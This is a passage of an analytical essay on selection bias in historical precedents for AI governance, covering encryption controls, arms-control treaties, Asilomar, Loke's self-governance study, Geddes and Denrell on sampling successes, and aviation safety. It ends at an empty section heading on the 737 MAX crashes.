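Vermeer defines governance failure as an outcome that people broadly consider adverse and that results from a breach of existing controls. The definition fits the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018, because the Chinese scientist responsible broke his country's regulations. It fits the cautionary tale of encryption less well. For about two decades, the US government restricted exports of products with strong encryption. By Vermeer's account, American software firms lost market share, cybersecurity at home suffered, and many people stopped trusting the National Security Agency. These harms came largely from the controls themselves rather than from breaches of them.

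The definition also leaves out failures of governance in which governments discussed a danger and then ignored it, because controls that were never adopted can't be breached. This omission matters a great deal for arguments about crises.

Success is also hard to measure. Vermeer lists the small number of states that have built nuclear weapons among the unequivocal successes of nuclear governance. Only ten have done so, whereas President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. If Kennedy's forecast was too high, comparing the outcome with it makes the treaties look more effective than they were.

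Vermeer's most useful comparisons are within a single technology, because more of the background stays the same. In 1979 the National Security Agency began to consult universities, and they agreed on a limited security review of cryptography research. Vermeer credits this consensus for the policy's early success. As commercial uses grew, the consensus broke down, and the government dismantled most of the export restrictions within a few years of a critical report in 1996.

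Genetic engineering offers a similar contrast. Researchers paused certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they agreed on restrictions at a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California. Later calls for a halt to heritable genetic changes in humans did not prevent the births of gene-edited babies in 2018. Vermeer concludes that agreement on norms is critical. He may be right, but other things also changed. Encryption acquired a large market, and the debate over human embryos involved more people, larger commercial interests and harder ethical questions than the debate over recombinant DNA.

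Encryption is the only failure among the four technologies, and it has more than one possible explanation. Vermeer finds that only encryption lacked physical assets that governments could control, and he warns against depending on controls over software or AI models. But encryption was also the case in which security and economic interests clashed most directly. A second failure with only one of these features would help to separate the two explanations.

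### What weak agreements add

Wasil and colleagues described the purpose, powers and governance of each of their five agreements, and then a case in which a member broke or undermined the agreement. The agreements differ greatly in strength. The IAEA and the OPCW can send inspectors into member states, and the START treaties allowed the United States and Russia to inspect each other's nuclear forces. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, has no inspectors, takes every decision by consensus and has no formal way to expel a member. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) relies mainly on its members' own commitments and reports.

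Comparing weak agreements with strong ones shows what can happen without inspectors. The BWC has none, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme while it was a member. The West learned of the programme's scope from defectors. A study of only the IAEA and the OPCW, which both have inspectors, would lack this contrast. Wasil and colleagues conclude from the comparison that verification is essential.

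The evidence is less clear-cut than the conclusion. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA's inspectors found a violation only afterwards. Outsiders thus gave the first public warning in this case, as they did under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has no inspectors. The IAEA's inspectors then confirmed the accusation, which allowed the agency to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The BWC has no formal process for inspections of this kind.

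Every one of the five agreements has a member that broke it or stands accused of undermining it. This follows from the way the researchers worked, since they looked for such a case each time. It also means that the mere presence of a violation cannot separate strong agreements from weak ones, whereas the response to the violation might:

- Iran faced sanctions, and in 2015 it accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections. The United States left that deal in 2018, and Iran later reduced its compliance.
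- The OPCW suspended Syria's rights and privileges in 2021 over its use of chemical weapons, but Russia protected Syria with vetoes in the Security Council.
- Russia halted inspections under New START, the latest of the START treaties, in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year.

These cases suggest that inspectors can help establish that a state has broken the rules, but that what happens next depends heavily on the most powerful states. This lesson is more modest than "verification is essential".

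What a failed agreement can teach also depends on why it failed. Wasil and colleagues give two accounts of why the United States rejected a proposed verification protocol for the BWC in 2001. In their case study, they write that the United States objected because a cheating state could still hide its work at undeclared sites. In their lessons, they attribute the rejection to concern about proprietary information and use it to illustrate the trade-off between transparency and privacy. Both concerns may have played a part, but the first calls for more intrusive inspections and the second for less intrusive ones.

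All five cases came into operation, so they show little about adoption. Two less successful arrangements are mentioned only in passing. START II never entered into force, and CoCom, the stricter Cold War body that preceded the Wassenaar Arrangement, closed in 1994. The researchers treated the START treaties as one case, which made START II part of a series that mostly worked. As a separate case, START II would have been a useful failure to compare with START I, because the subject and the main parties were nearly the same but the result was different.

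### Events that make a risk plausible

Loke's study is the most directly relevant to the hope that a warning shot will lead to restraint. Loke uses "self-governance" to mean coordination among private actors on issues without an obvious link to profit, with little involvement from governments or standards bodies.

Loke gathered 20 leads by searching the internet, skimming the literature and asking colleagues. After an hour or two on each, Loke rated it 1, 3 or 5 on three criteria: how far private actors led the effort (P), how far it involved technology (T), and how far it addressed harm to third parties (H). The composite score was a weighted average:

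score = (2P + 2T + H) / 5

An effort with top marks for private leadership and technology but the lowest mark for harm would score 4.2. The formula does not include success, so the scoring does not favour efforts that worked. The search for leads might favour them, because famous efforts are easier to find. Loke used the ratings and intuition to narrow the list to seven cases, and dropped the creation of the American Air Commerce Act for lack of information.

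That left six efforts. Loke considers two of them the most successful: the campaign by Leó Szilárd and other physicists to keep nuclear research from Germany, and the Asilomar conference. Biology journals that tried to restrict publication of dangerous research had low to moderate success. Companies that make synthetic DNA agreed on standards for screening orders, while efforts in synthetic biology and nanotechnology failed.

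Others might classify these outcomes differently. Grace, for example, reached a more doubtful verdict on Szilárd's campaign, according to Hatz. Because the sample has only six cases, reclassifying one can change the overall pattern.

Loke found that in the successful cases, events had made the risk seem plausible. Szilárd's campaign made progress as the war and the threat of a German nuclear lead became more serious. Asilomar followed experimental results that suggested a hazard, and took place around the time the Biological Weapons Convention created a strong norm against biological weapons. The September 11 and anthrax attacks of 2001 raised awareness of bioterrorism before several of the later efforts in biology. Nanotechnology had relatively few such events, and the effort there failed.

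Loke infers that abstract arguments about distant dangers may not be enough to start self-governance in AI. People worried about advanced AI could therefore connect long-term dangers with present problems such as data privacy and biased algorithms. They could also try to identify possible alarm signals in advance, so they are ready to act if one occurs.

These events varied. The attacks of 2001 were disasters, but Asilomar followed laboratory results and a treaty. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that people restrain themselves only after a risk seems real, but not to the idea that many people must be harmed first.

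Loke wanted to know what makes self-governance more likely to *occur*, but all six efforts in the sample occurred. Answering the question would also require cases in which a field faced a similar risk and did nothing. The six efforts can only help to explain why some attempts succeed and others fail. The synthetic biology effort is an exception to the pattern, because it came after the anthrax attacks and still failed. Loke links this failure to a lack of support from gatekeepers, such as journals and large corporate customers.

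Loke lists five factors in all:

- a salient risk
- the threat of government regulation
- a small field or industry
- support from gatekeepers
- support from scientists with strong credentials

The most successful efforts strongly showed all or almost all of the features under study, which makes it hard to say which features mattered. Loke acknowledges this and is wary of inferring causes from a few stories.

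A commenter on the study suggested turning the ratings into numbers and testing whether any factor was associated with success. Six cases are too few for this to settle much. Suppose three efforts succeeded and three failed, and one factor was present in all three successes and none of the failures. There are 20 ways to choose three cases out of six, so a factor unrelated to success would still match perfectly 1 time in 20. If all five factors were present in three cases each and were unrelated to success and to one another, the chance that at least one would match by luck would be 1 − (19/20)⁵, or about 23%.

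Another commenter accepted that a risk must be salient and plausible, but questioned the advice Loke drew from this. The commenter argued that the cases do not show that the best way to make people take extreme risks seriously is to connect them with smaller present ones or to look out for alarm signals. The nuclear and biological dangers in the study were much more violent and dramatic than privacy lapses or algorithmic bias, so the cases might, if anything, support talking directly about the extreme risks of AI. The objection is sound, because Loke compared efforts with and without a salient risk, not different ways of making a risk salient.

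Loke also observed that governments usually developed and codified the rules later. After Asilomar, for example, the National Institutes of Health made the conference's recommendations a condition of funding. But official rules can be weaker than the private ones that came before them. The American government's guidance on synthetic DNA was weaker than either of the standards that companies had already agreed on.

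### Comparisons since 2025

More recent comparisons do not use stricter rules. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws lessons from nuclear safety, climate change, international trade and public health, which it introduces as fields where the international community has established global frameworks. This rule selects on the outcome, at least for adoption, because it excludes any field in which states tried and failed to establish one. Al Ramiah and colleagues sorted their precedents into binding regimes with strong verification and non-binding efforts at coordination. This grouping ensures some variety in how the precedents were designed, but does not ensure that their results varied.

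Choosing working institutions as precedents for AI governance is not new. The precedents at a 2020 workshop, summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems* (2020), included the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies responsibly managed forests, and the International Organization for Standardization, both working bodies. AI Safety Fundamentals' reading collection, *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, covers a wider range, including the uncertain early years of nuclear control and the adoption of electricity by armed forces. Its editors selected cases for their relevance, choosing those that are "arguably informative for AI governance".

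A larger comparison may be in preparation. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* says that people have balanced innovation with safety "numerous times in the past" for other emerging technologies. The comparative analyses it relies on include one by Villalobos, Maas and Winter that it lists as forthcoming. That analysis appears to be unpublished, so nobody outside the project can check how its cases were chosen.

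The Future of Life Institute states that the most effective international agreements have robust verification and enforcement. Examples of effective agreements cannot show how much these features contribute, because some ineffective agreements may have them too.

### The missing study

A study of how often crises lead to lasting reform has to start from crises rather than institutions. No study in the AI governance literature appears to take all crises of a stated kind and record whether lasting reform followed.

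To avoid favoring success stories, a comparative study would need to draw its cases from a population that researchers could list without knowing what happened afterwards, such as every industrial accident that killed at least 50 people between 1950 and 2010 in a set of countries with good records. The criterion must concern the crisis and not its consequences, since a list of "accidents that changed the industry" would leave out those that changed nothing. Near-misses would be harder to list, because people may remember them only when something came of them.

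The researchers would record how far each crisis got in the reform sequence, and they would need to judge effect separately from survival. Two people should code each case independently from written definitions, so that readers can see how often the coders disagree. The conflicting verdicts on Szilárd's campaign suggest that they would disagree often.

Reforms that followed recent crises are hard to classify, because a reform adopted in 2020 cannot pass a ten-year test before 2030. Researchers would underestimate how durable reforms are if they counted it as a failure now, and overestimate it if they counted it as a success. They should either leave such cases out of the ten-year figure or use a method that allows for incomplete follow-up.

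The study would also need a comparison group, because governments sometimes pass reforms without a crisis. Suppose lasting reform began within five years after 30% of crises. The crises would have made little difference if reform also began in 25% of comparable five-year periods without a crisis, but a large difference if it began in only 2% of them.

Even a moderate sample could give a useful answer. If 25 of 100 crises led to lasting reform, the 95% confidence interval, which expresses the uncertainty from random sampling, would run from about 17% to 35%. If only the two most successful of the six efforts in Loke's study count as successes, the interval would run from about 4% to 78%. Even that interval would be valid only if the six were a random sample, which they were not.

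At Loke's pace of an hour or two per case, a first pass over 100 crises would take 100 to 200 hours. Full coding would take much longer, since Loke found an hour too short to judge how complex a case was or whether the parties' interests conflicted. Deciding which crises resemble a future AI incident would be harder. Industrial accidents are fairly easy to list, but a national government can often change factory rules on its own, while many proposals for AI need rival states to agree.

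## How choosing successes distorts the lesson

To explain why some crises end in lasting reform, a researcher has to find something that those crises had and the others lacked. Successful cases show what they have in common, but not whether the failures had it too. Studying only successes therefore makes it easy to mistake a shared feature for a cause. Researchers have found this in studies of both countries and companies.

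### Labour repression, revolution and inflation

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) checked whether three well-known arguments from comparative politics held up with different cases or years.

Scholars who wanted to know why some developing countries had grown so quickly usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers during the years of fastest growth, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Their explanation was that cheap, disciplined workers help exporters and attract foreign investors.

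Geddes tested the idea on developing countries in general. She used the US State Department's human rights reports to score each country from 1 to 4. A score of 1 meant that unions were free and went on strike fairly often, while a 4 meant that unions were illegal or wholly under government control, or that violence against workers was very severe. She then compared the scores with growth in gross national product per person between 1960 and 1982.

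The answer depended on which countries she included. Among the five favourites, growth was unrelated to the level of labour repression, which was fairly high in all of them. Among East Asian countries, the more repressive ones grew faster, and a straight line through the data accounted for 56% of the variation in growth (R² = 0.56). In the wider sample, the line accounted for 7% (R² = 0.07) and sloped slightly downwards. Slow-growing countries there repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones.

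Specialists on East Asia chose their countries by region, but economies there grew by 5.2% a year on average, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing by region amounted to choosing by outcome. Choosing famous institutions has the same effect if institutions become famous by succeeding. Geddes did not claim to have proved that repression has no effect on growth, because comparing only two variables can miss a relationship that other factors hide.

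Geddes's second example is closer to the question of crises and reform. The sociologist Theda Skocpol studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and argued that military defeats, threats of invasion and colonial struggles contributed to nearly all revolutionary crises. Skocpol used contrasting cases, such as Prussia and Japan, for other parts of her argument but not for this one. Geddes therefore looked at Latin American countries whose landowners and villages met the conditions that Skocpol thought a revolution required. She counted a country as severely threatened if it lost a war and also suffered invasion or lost territory, and she allowed 20 years for a revolution to follow.

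Geddes found eight such defeats. Only one, Bolivia's in 1935, preceded a revolution, which came in 1952. Someone who knew only the three famous revolutions would have expected far more. The eight cases are not all independent, since Peru and Bolivia lost the same wars in 1839 and 1883, and Geddes accepts that another measure of threat might give a different result. The hope that a warning shot will lead to AI regulation is much like Skocpol's claim, because in both a shock produces a large change if the conditions are right. It should be tested the same way, by starting with the shocks and checking how often the change followed.

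The third example concerns a study's end date. The economist Albert Hirschman ended his study of Chilean inflation in 1961, when the rate had fallen from 84% in 1955 to 10%, and he suggested that politicians and rival groups would learn to control inflation. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign of such learning. The same problem arises with institutions. A history of the Iran nuclear deal that stopped in 2017 could have called it a success, but the United States left the deal a year later. A fixed test, such as survival for ten years, at least prevents an author from choosing a flattering end date.

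### What survivors make look wise

Companies that fail tend to disappear from view, so managers who learn by watching other companies see mostly survivors. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell concluded that a risky practice can therefore seem to improve performance among the survivors even if it has no relation to performance among all the companies that started out. He reasoned from how failure removes companies from the sample, whereas Geddes used data on real countries.

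Suppose 100 cautious companies each earn 5% a year. Among 100 daring companies, half earn 15%, and the other half lose 5% and go bankrupt. Both groups average 5%. But an observer who looks only after the bankruptcies will see 100 cautious companies earning 5% and 50 daring ones earning 15%, and may well conclude that taking risks raises returns.

Denrell had the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies, according to an article for Stanford's business school by Krakovsky (2004). The speaker praised the founders for persisting after early failures and winning support from sceptics. Denrell realised that a founder also needs these qualities to fail spectacularly, because a bad project loses the most money when somebody persists with it and persuades others to fund it.

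Ambitious treaties may resemble risky companies. Suppose proposals for strong inspectorates usually either work well or never enter into force, while modest agreements usually survive but achieve little. A survey of treaties in operation would then correctly show that strong agencies outperform weak ones. But this wouldn't mean that governments should ask for a strong agency, because the survey leaves out the proposals that never entered into force.

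Better records would only partly solve the problem. Krakovsky reports Denrell's view that people describe the same conduct differently once they know the outcome, calling a gamble visionary if it succeeded and reckless if it failed. Historians who know that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan may consider the plan naive for reasons they would have overlooked if Moscow had accepted it.

An agency's long survival is not a reliable sign of its quality. In a simple model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), the average skill of survivors can rise at first and then fall as selection continues. Nobody has shown that this happens to international agencies, but the possibility is a reason to check what an old agency has achieved before copying it.

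### One hundred crises

An invented example shows how much the lesson depends on the missing failures. Suppose 100 crises occurred and 20 ended in lasting reform. Eighteen of those 20 involved a visible disaster, such as a crash or explosion that killed many people, and the other two were near-misses. An author who studies only the 20 successes finds that 90% began with a visible disaster, and infers that visible disasters bring about reform.

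Whether the author is right depends on the other 80 crises, which count here as failures. The table shows two possibilities.

| | Disasters common among failures | Disasters less common among failures |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with a visible disaster | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Failures with a visible disaster | 72 of 80 | 24 of 80 |
| Chance of lasting reform after a visible disaster | 18 of 90, or 20% | 18 of 42, or 43% |
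| Chance of lasting reform without one | 2 of 10, or 20% | 2 of 58, or 3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1 | 3 |

Suppose 20 of 100 attempts at reform succeeded, and 18 of those 20 had a visible disaster. If 72 of the 80 failures also had one, the chance of reform is 20% with or without a visible disaster. If only 24 of the failures had one, the chance is 43% with a visible disaster and 3% without. An author who reads only the 20 success stories cannot tell which is true, because those stories are identical in both cases.

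The last row gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common a feature is among successes than among failures:

likelihood ratio = P(feature | success) / P(feature | failure)

If 90% of the failures also involved a visible disaster, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and knowing that a crisis involved one doesn't help us predict whether reform will last. If only 30% did, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Denrell's joke example of a feature with a ratio of about 1 is toothbrushing. He tells his students that all successful executives brush their teeth, but nobody thinks this explains their success.

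The absence of a feature also has a likelihood ratio. In the right-hand column, 2 of the 20 successes and 56 of the 80 failures had no visible disaster, so the ratio is 0.1 / 0.7, or one seventh. A near-miss would therefore count against reform more heavily than a disaster would count in its favour.

An author who studies only successes knows the numerator of the ratio but not the denominator. The true ratio could be below 1. If all 80 failures had involved visible disasters, reform would have followed 18 of 98 disasters (18%) and both near-misses. Disasters would then seem to hinder reform, but the success stories would be the same.

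A researcher can do much better by adding a fair sample of failures. If 20 failures are drawn at random from the right-hand column and compared with the 20 successes, about six of those failures would have had a visible disaster. The estimated ratio would be (18/20) / (6/20) = 3, which is correct. But in this study reform would have followed 18 of 24 disasters, or 75%, when the true figure is 43%. A balanced set of cases can show how informative a feature is, but not how often crises lead to reform, because the researcher fixed the number of successes and failures in advance. Finding the base rate requires a count of all comparable crises.

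### How failures drop out of the record

Even authors who look for failures may find few. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) illustrates this with a story about shipwrecked sailors who said that dolphins nudged them to safety. In the story, marine biologists later found that dolphins playfully push swimmers in every direction, but the sailors pushed out to sea never returned to describe it.

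Failed reforms leave some traces, but the record thins out at each stage of the reform sequence. Many crises never produce a formal proposal, so historians have no text or vote to look up. Researchers who study nonregimes, which are shared problems that states have no agreement to regulate, have to search for such cases deliberately.

A plan that is never adopted may leave a draft and some speeches, but no annual reports, inspection records or decades of budgets. Scholars tend to study cases that left such records. Denrell and Kovacs (2008), in *Selective Sampling of Empirical Settings in Organizational Studies*, point out that most research on organisations relies on historical data and typically concentrates on widely diffused practices and large populations because more data are available about them.

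Governments also choose which treaties to join, and von Stein (2005) points out in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that they are likely to put time and resources into agreements they already have some interest in keeping. If most members of a treaty obey it, the treaty may have changed their behaviour, attracted states that would have behaved well anyway, or both. The members' record alone therefore does not show how the treaty would affect a reluctant state, which is often the one that matters most. Signorino (2002) describes history as "one grand selection model", since actors' choices determine which cases researchers can later observe.

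When an organisation closes, its staff move on and no press office explains what it achieved or why governments should copy it. Other organisations keep their name and headquarters but do very little, and these can be listed as successes by mistake. In *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020), Julia Gray warns that researchers miss this inertia if they record only whether an international organisation still exists. In a later policy brief, Gray suggests comparing an organisation's current level of meetings and activities with its past level.

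Finally, authors themselves choose successes because they want something to copy. When Denrell asked experts on "best practices" whether they had looked at failures as well as successes, some said they hadn't because they were interested in success. According to Gisselquist's *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, academic political scientists quite commonly admit that they chose their cases for practical reasons and worked out the comparison afterwards.

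Random sampling cannot correct for missing failures if they are no longer in the population being sampled. Geddes imagines sixteenth-century states that failed to adopt some military innovation, lost their wars and became parts of other states. A researcher who randomly sampled the states that remained in the eighteenth century would find that they all had the innovation, and would have no defeated states to compare them with.

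Uneven records could make lasting reform seem more common than it was. Suppose a researcher studying the 100 invented crises can find 18 of the 20 that led to lasting reform but only 8 of the 80 that did not. Lasting reform would seem to follow 18 of 26 crises, or 69%, instead of 20%.

The likelihood ratio could also be wrong, because disasters probably leave better records than near-misses, even when no reform follows. In the right-hand column of the table, 24 failures had a visible disaster and 56 did not. If the researcher finds eight of these failures, six disasters and two near-misses, and nine in ten of the recorded successes had a disaster, the ratio would be 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2 instead of 3. The researcher would conclude that visible disasters hardly matter, when they matter a good deal. Uneven records can therefore hide a real cause as well as suggest a false one, so anyone who calls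 for including more failures has to include the near-misses that people forgot.

### What a single success can show

Success stories still have uses. Geddes calls studies of cases chosen by outcome ideal for examining how outcomes come about and for finding possible causes, but says they cannot test the theories drawn from them. One successful institution can serve at least four purposes in an argument about AI.

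One working agency is enough to prove that an arrangement is possible, but only the kind of arrangement that actually happened. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear material under an agreement that suited the major powers. Its existence does not prove that the same powers could agree to inspections of their most valuable computer systems.

Institutions that treat a working agency as a design to copy can learn from it how to train inspectors, protect trade secrets and handle a disputed finding. Hatz notes that discovering that a successful nuclear policy would probably not work for AI is itself an important lesson. But a single agency cannot show which parts of its design made it work. The IAEA's success, for example, is equally consistent with its board, laboratory and inspection system all having been essential and with only one of them having mattered. Separating their effects requires comparison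 with other agencies that lacked one of the parts.

Choosing only successes is the right method for testing whether a condition is necessary. The claim that lasting reform *requires* a visible disaster is about successes only, so a single lasting reform without a disaster refutes it. The two near-misses among the 20 invented successes would be enough, whatever happened in the other 80 crises. Likewise, governments founded the International Telegraph Union without any disaster, which refutes the idea that states create international institutions only after one.

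Confirming a necessary condition is harder than refuting it. Suppose all 20 successes had involved a visible disaster. Even if they were a random sample of all lasting reforms, up to 14% of lasting reforms could have happened without a disaster, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that share, a sample of 20 would miss every exception about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even a necessary condition is little help in predicting success if it is also present in most failures.

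The result also depends on how the condition is defined. In the Latin American test, the Mexican revolution of 1910 and the Nicaraguan revolution of 1979 occurred without a recent defeat in war. Geddes did not treat them as refuting Skocpol, because she had set a higher threshold for a threat than Skocpol did, and both countries might have been under enough foreign pressure to meet Skocpol's. But she argued that any measure loose enough to include them would also add dozens of years in which other countries were threatened and had no revolution. Similarly, an author can usually find some alarming event before any institution was created, but if the standard for a crisis is that low, a great many crises led to no new institution.

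A historian can trace the steps between a crisis and a reform, and check whether the people who drafted the rules were responding to the disaster or to something else. This can undermine a popular story about a single case, as Röhrlich's account of Eisenhower's mixed motives for proposing the IAEA undermines the idea that a shocked world set out to stop the bomb. It can also support a causal claim, for instance if a draft had been stuck for years and then passed within weeks of an accident that every speech cited.

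Failed reforms may have followed the same well-documented path as a successful one until the final step, with the same hearings, speeches and drafts preceding a bill that died in committee. This matters even to writers who care about only one case. Claiming that an accident caused a reform implies that the reform would not have happened without it, and much of the evidence for that comes from other cases. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a discussion of selection bias in qualitative research, also argues that researchers should worry about the problem even if they don't want to generalise from their cases.

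### Choosing the right population

Barbara Koremenos and Smith argued in 2014 that researchers and critics sometimes overstate the importance of selection because they misunderstand which population a study is about. *Selection issues in international cooperation data sets* (2016), an appendix to Koremenos's book on treaty design, summarises their argument.

Koremenos and Smith set out a procedure for checking whether selection undermines a conclusion. If the data come from exactly the population the researcher wants to describe, selection poses no further problem. If not, the data may still be good enough, provided the observed cases are in effect a random subset with respect to the relationship under study. Selection is a reason to distrust the conclusion only when neither condition holds.

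Koremenos studies how states design international agreements, so she drew a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from those registered with the United Nations. The sample can reasonably omit treaties nobody signed, because she wants to know what states put into the treaties they do conclude.

Her sample also helps correct for the attention given to famous agreements. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the book's first chapter, puts the number of agreements and amendments in force at nearly 200,000, but observers concentrate on a few large agreements and the organisations they create, such as the World Trade Organization. The typical agreement in the sample has a fixed end date and does not create a new intergovernmental body. About half of the agreements contain some provision for resolving disputes, and just over half provide for monitoring.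 International organisations have a formal role in monitoring 63% of disarmament agreements, but less than a quarter of other security agreements. Someone designing an AI treaty could learn from this sample, but not from a study of famous agencies, that states often cooperate without anything like the IAEA.

The reply by Koremenos and Smith is a valid defense of some of the work on AI precedents. Wasil and colleagues ask how five security agreements operate and what happens when members break them, and agreements in operation are suitable cases for answering that. The reply does not justify citing the same agreements to argue that an AI disaster would probably lead to a treaty, because that is a claim about crises.

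Rules other than random selection are also defensible, and with very few cases one of them may be better. Geddes accepts any rule that is unrelated to the outcome. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used computer simulations to compare rules for choosing cases, and found that some led to valid conclusions about causes much more reliably than others. An author who compares precedents for AI should therefore state the rule used to choose them, so that readers can judge whether it suits the question.

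### The opposite bias

Some fields have the reverse problem. *Change in policy regimes for disaster risk reduction in Fiji and Nepal* criticises research on reducing the risk from natural hazards for dwelling on failures and neglecting progress, particularly in developing countries. It argues that this is partly because scholars expect vulnerable countries to struggle, and so pay less attention when they do not.

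Studying only failures distorts the lesson just as much. An author who looked only at the 80 failures in the right-hand column of the table would find that 24 of them involved a visible disaster. The author might conclude that disasters do not lead to reform, and would not learn that reform followed 43% of the visible disasters.

Fiji and Nepal both changed their policies on disaster risk in unexpected ways, and large disasters sped up the change in both countries. Continuity in political leadership helped Fiji, while change in Nepal depended on international pressure. These findings count against the belief that poor countries cannot reform after a disaster. They are weaker support for the general claim that disasters open the way to reform, because the study was designed to explain change that had already happened. It corrects a bias towards failures by examining two successes, but it includes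 no similar countries where disasters changed little.

Official inquiries encourage a focus on failure, since governments usually hold them after something has gone wrong. *GPS-Bench* used official inquiries into 11 governance failures to check its classifications. It classes three scandals over computer systems as failures of verification: the Dutch childcare benefits algorithm, Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments, and the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software. Better checks might well have prevented all three. But to estimate how much difference checks make, a researcher would also need to know how many government computer systems had equally poor checks and caused no scandal. Public inquiries don't provide that number because they aren't held into systems that caused no scandal.

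## Aviation safety and nuclear arms control as success stories

Aviation safety and nuclear arms control, two popular sources of precedents for AI governance, both have real achievements. Airline crashes have become rare, and most countries that could build a nuclear weapon have not done so. But brief accounts of these successes omit failures in both fields. Governments tried and failed to prevent the use of aircraft as weapons against cities, and since February 2026 no treaty has limited the nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia. Whether either field counts as a success depends on which danger a speaker is considering and the year in which their account ends.

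### Crashes and bombs

Between the world wars, many people feared aircraft bombing cities more than aircraft crashing. Campaigners and diplomats drew up plans to put aviation under international control, which the historian Waqar Zaidi has traced from 1920 to 1945. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies early attempts to control the atomic bomb. It suggests that aviation may be the next best example, after the bomb, of great powers seriously discussing how to avoid an arms race in a new technology.

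The planners faced a dual-use problem much like the one in AI. Air forces could convert airliners into bombers, so a ban on bombers alone would have left a loophole. Some plans would have put civil airlines under international supervision too. Governments discussed aviation at the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932, but the conference ended without an agreement.

Informal restraint failed as well. In an excerpt that AI Safety Fundamentals reprints, Paul Scharre recounts that Germany and Britain tried to avoid bombing civilians in the Second World War, but their restraint broke down. Yet neither country used poison gas against the other. Scharre argues that "no gas" was a simple rule that both sides could recognise, unlike limits on bombing targets. Fear of retaliation alone cannot explain the difference, since each side could retaliate with either weapon.

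In 1944, governments meeting in Chicago signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which provided for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and expressly excluded military aircraft. People who cite ICAO as a success are therefore considering crashes but not bombing. No country gains when its own airliners crash, but a country at war may gain from bombing its enemy. ICAO is a reasonable precedent for people worried about AI accidents, but the interwar plans, none of which came into operation, are a closer precedent for those worried about a race between rival powers.

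ICAO also has less power than its reputation might suggest. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) explains that a body modelled on ICAO would broadly monitor and certify whole jurisdictions, while one modelled on the IAEA would monitor individual firms and facilities and might inspect them itself. ICAO also has no equivalent of the NPT to support it. Belfield considers these differences a matter of degree. Still, national regulators, manufacturers and airlines do much of the daily work of keeping airliners safe, so ICAO deserves only part of the credit for the safety record.

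### From a collision to an agency

The FAA, Amodei's model for testing AI, is a clearer example of reform after a disaster. In 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing everyone on board. Controllers were not keeping aircraft apart in that airspace, so the pilots had to look out for one another. In 1958, Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act, which created a single agency to manage air traffic and write safety rules. The reform was thus adopted, and the agency went into operation and has survived to this day.

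Even so, the Grand Canyon collision did not lead to an agency by itself. Two more airliners collided with military jets in the spring of 1958, shortly before Congress took up the bill. At the start of that year, the Grand Canyon collision had led to modest changes but no unified agency. It is also unclear how to count the case. The success rate is one in three if the collisions are separate crises and 100% if they are parts of one crisis.

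The reform was also easier than an international one because the United States already regulated its own airspace, and Congress could reorganise that work without asking a rival country to allow inspections of its airfields.

People also admire how the system investigates accidents. Under ICAO's rules, investigators try to prevent the next accident rather than assign blame. The United States also separated its investigators from its regulator, because the regulator's decisions may have contributed to a crash. Hatz describes a study by Ortega that uses incident reporting in aviation and nuclear power as a model for AI. Ortega recommends that AI developers decide ahead of time which events they must report. A company could do this without an agency like the FAA, so the advice does not depend on how often governments establish such agencies.

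### Why flying became safer

The fatal accident rate for airline flights is a small fraction of what it was in the 1950s. Regulators deserve some of the credit, but so does better technology. Jet engines proved more reliable than the piston engines they replaced, navigation and weather forecasting improved, and pilots could rehearse emergencies in simulators. Airlines also had strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes, which kill passengers, deter other customers and destroy expensive aircraft.

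Even the share of the improvement due to oversight is hard to determine. Suppose the rate fell from 20 fatal accidents per million flights to 1 because better aircraft divided it by five and better oversight divided it by four. If the aircraft improved first, they cut the rate from 20 to 4 and oversight then cut it from 4 to 1, so oversight seems to account for only 3 of the 19 points. If oversight improved first, it cut the rate from 20 to 5 and seems to account for 15 points. Oversight divides the rate by four in both cases, but its share of the improvement is either 16% or 79%, depending on the order.

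A more useful question is how many crashes there would be today without oversight. In this example there would be four times as many, whichever order we choose. But real causes are less separate. For example, regulators have required airlines to install warning devices that engineers invented, and a device saves few lives if airlines do not buy it.

Comparing countries that fly the same aircraft models would help isolate the effect of regulation, because the technology is then roughly constant. Airlines in different regions have had different accident rates while flying similar Boeing and Airbus models, which suggests that safety depends on more than aircraft design. However, richer countries tend to have better airports and more training as well as stronger regulators. The best evidence would come from a country that reformed its regulator while its fleet, airports and crews stayed much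 the same.

Commercial incentives for safety may be weaker in AI than in aviation. The victims of a plane crash are mostly the airline's own customers, but a person who uses an AI system to build a weapon harms people who never bought the system. An AI regulator with the FAA's powers might therefore get less help from the market and have to do more itself.

### What the 737 MAX crashes tested

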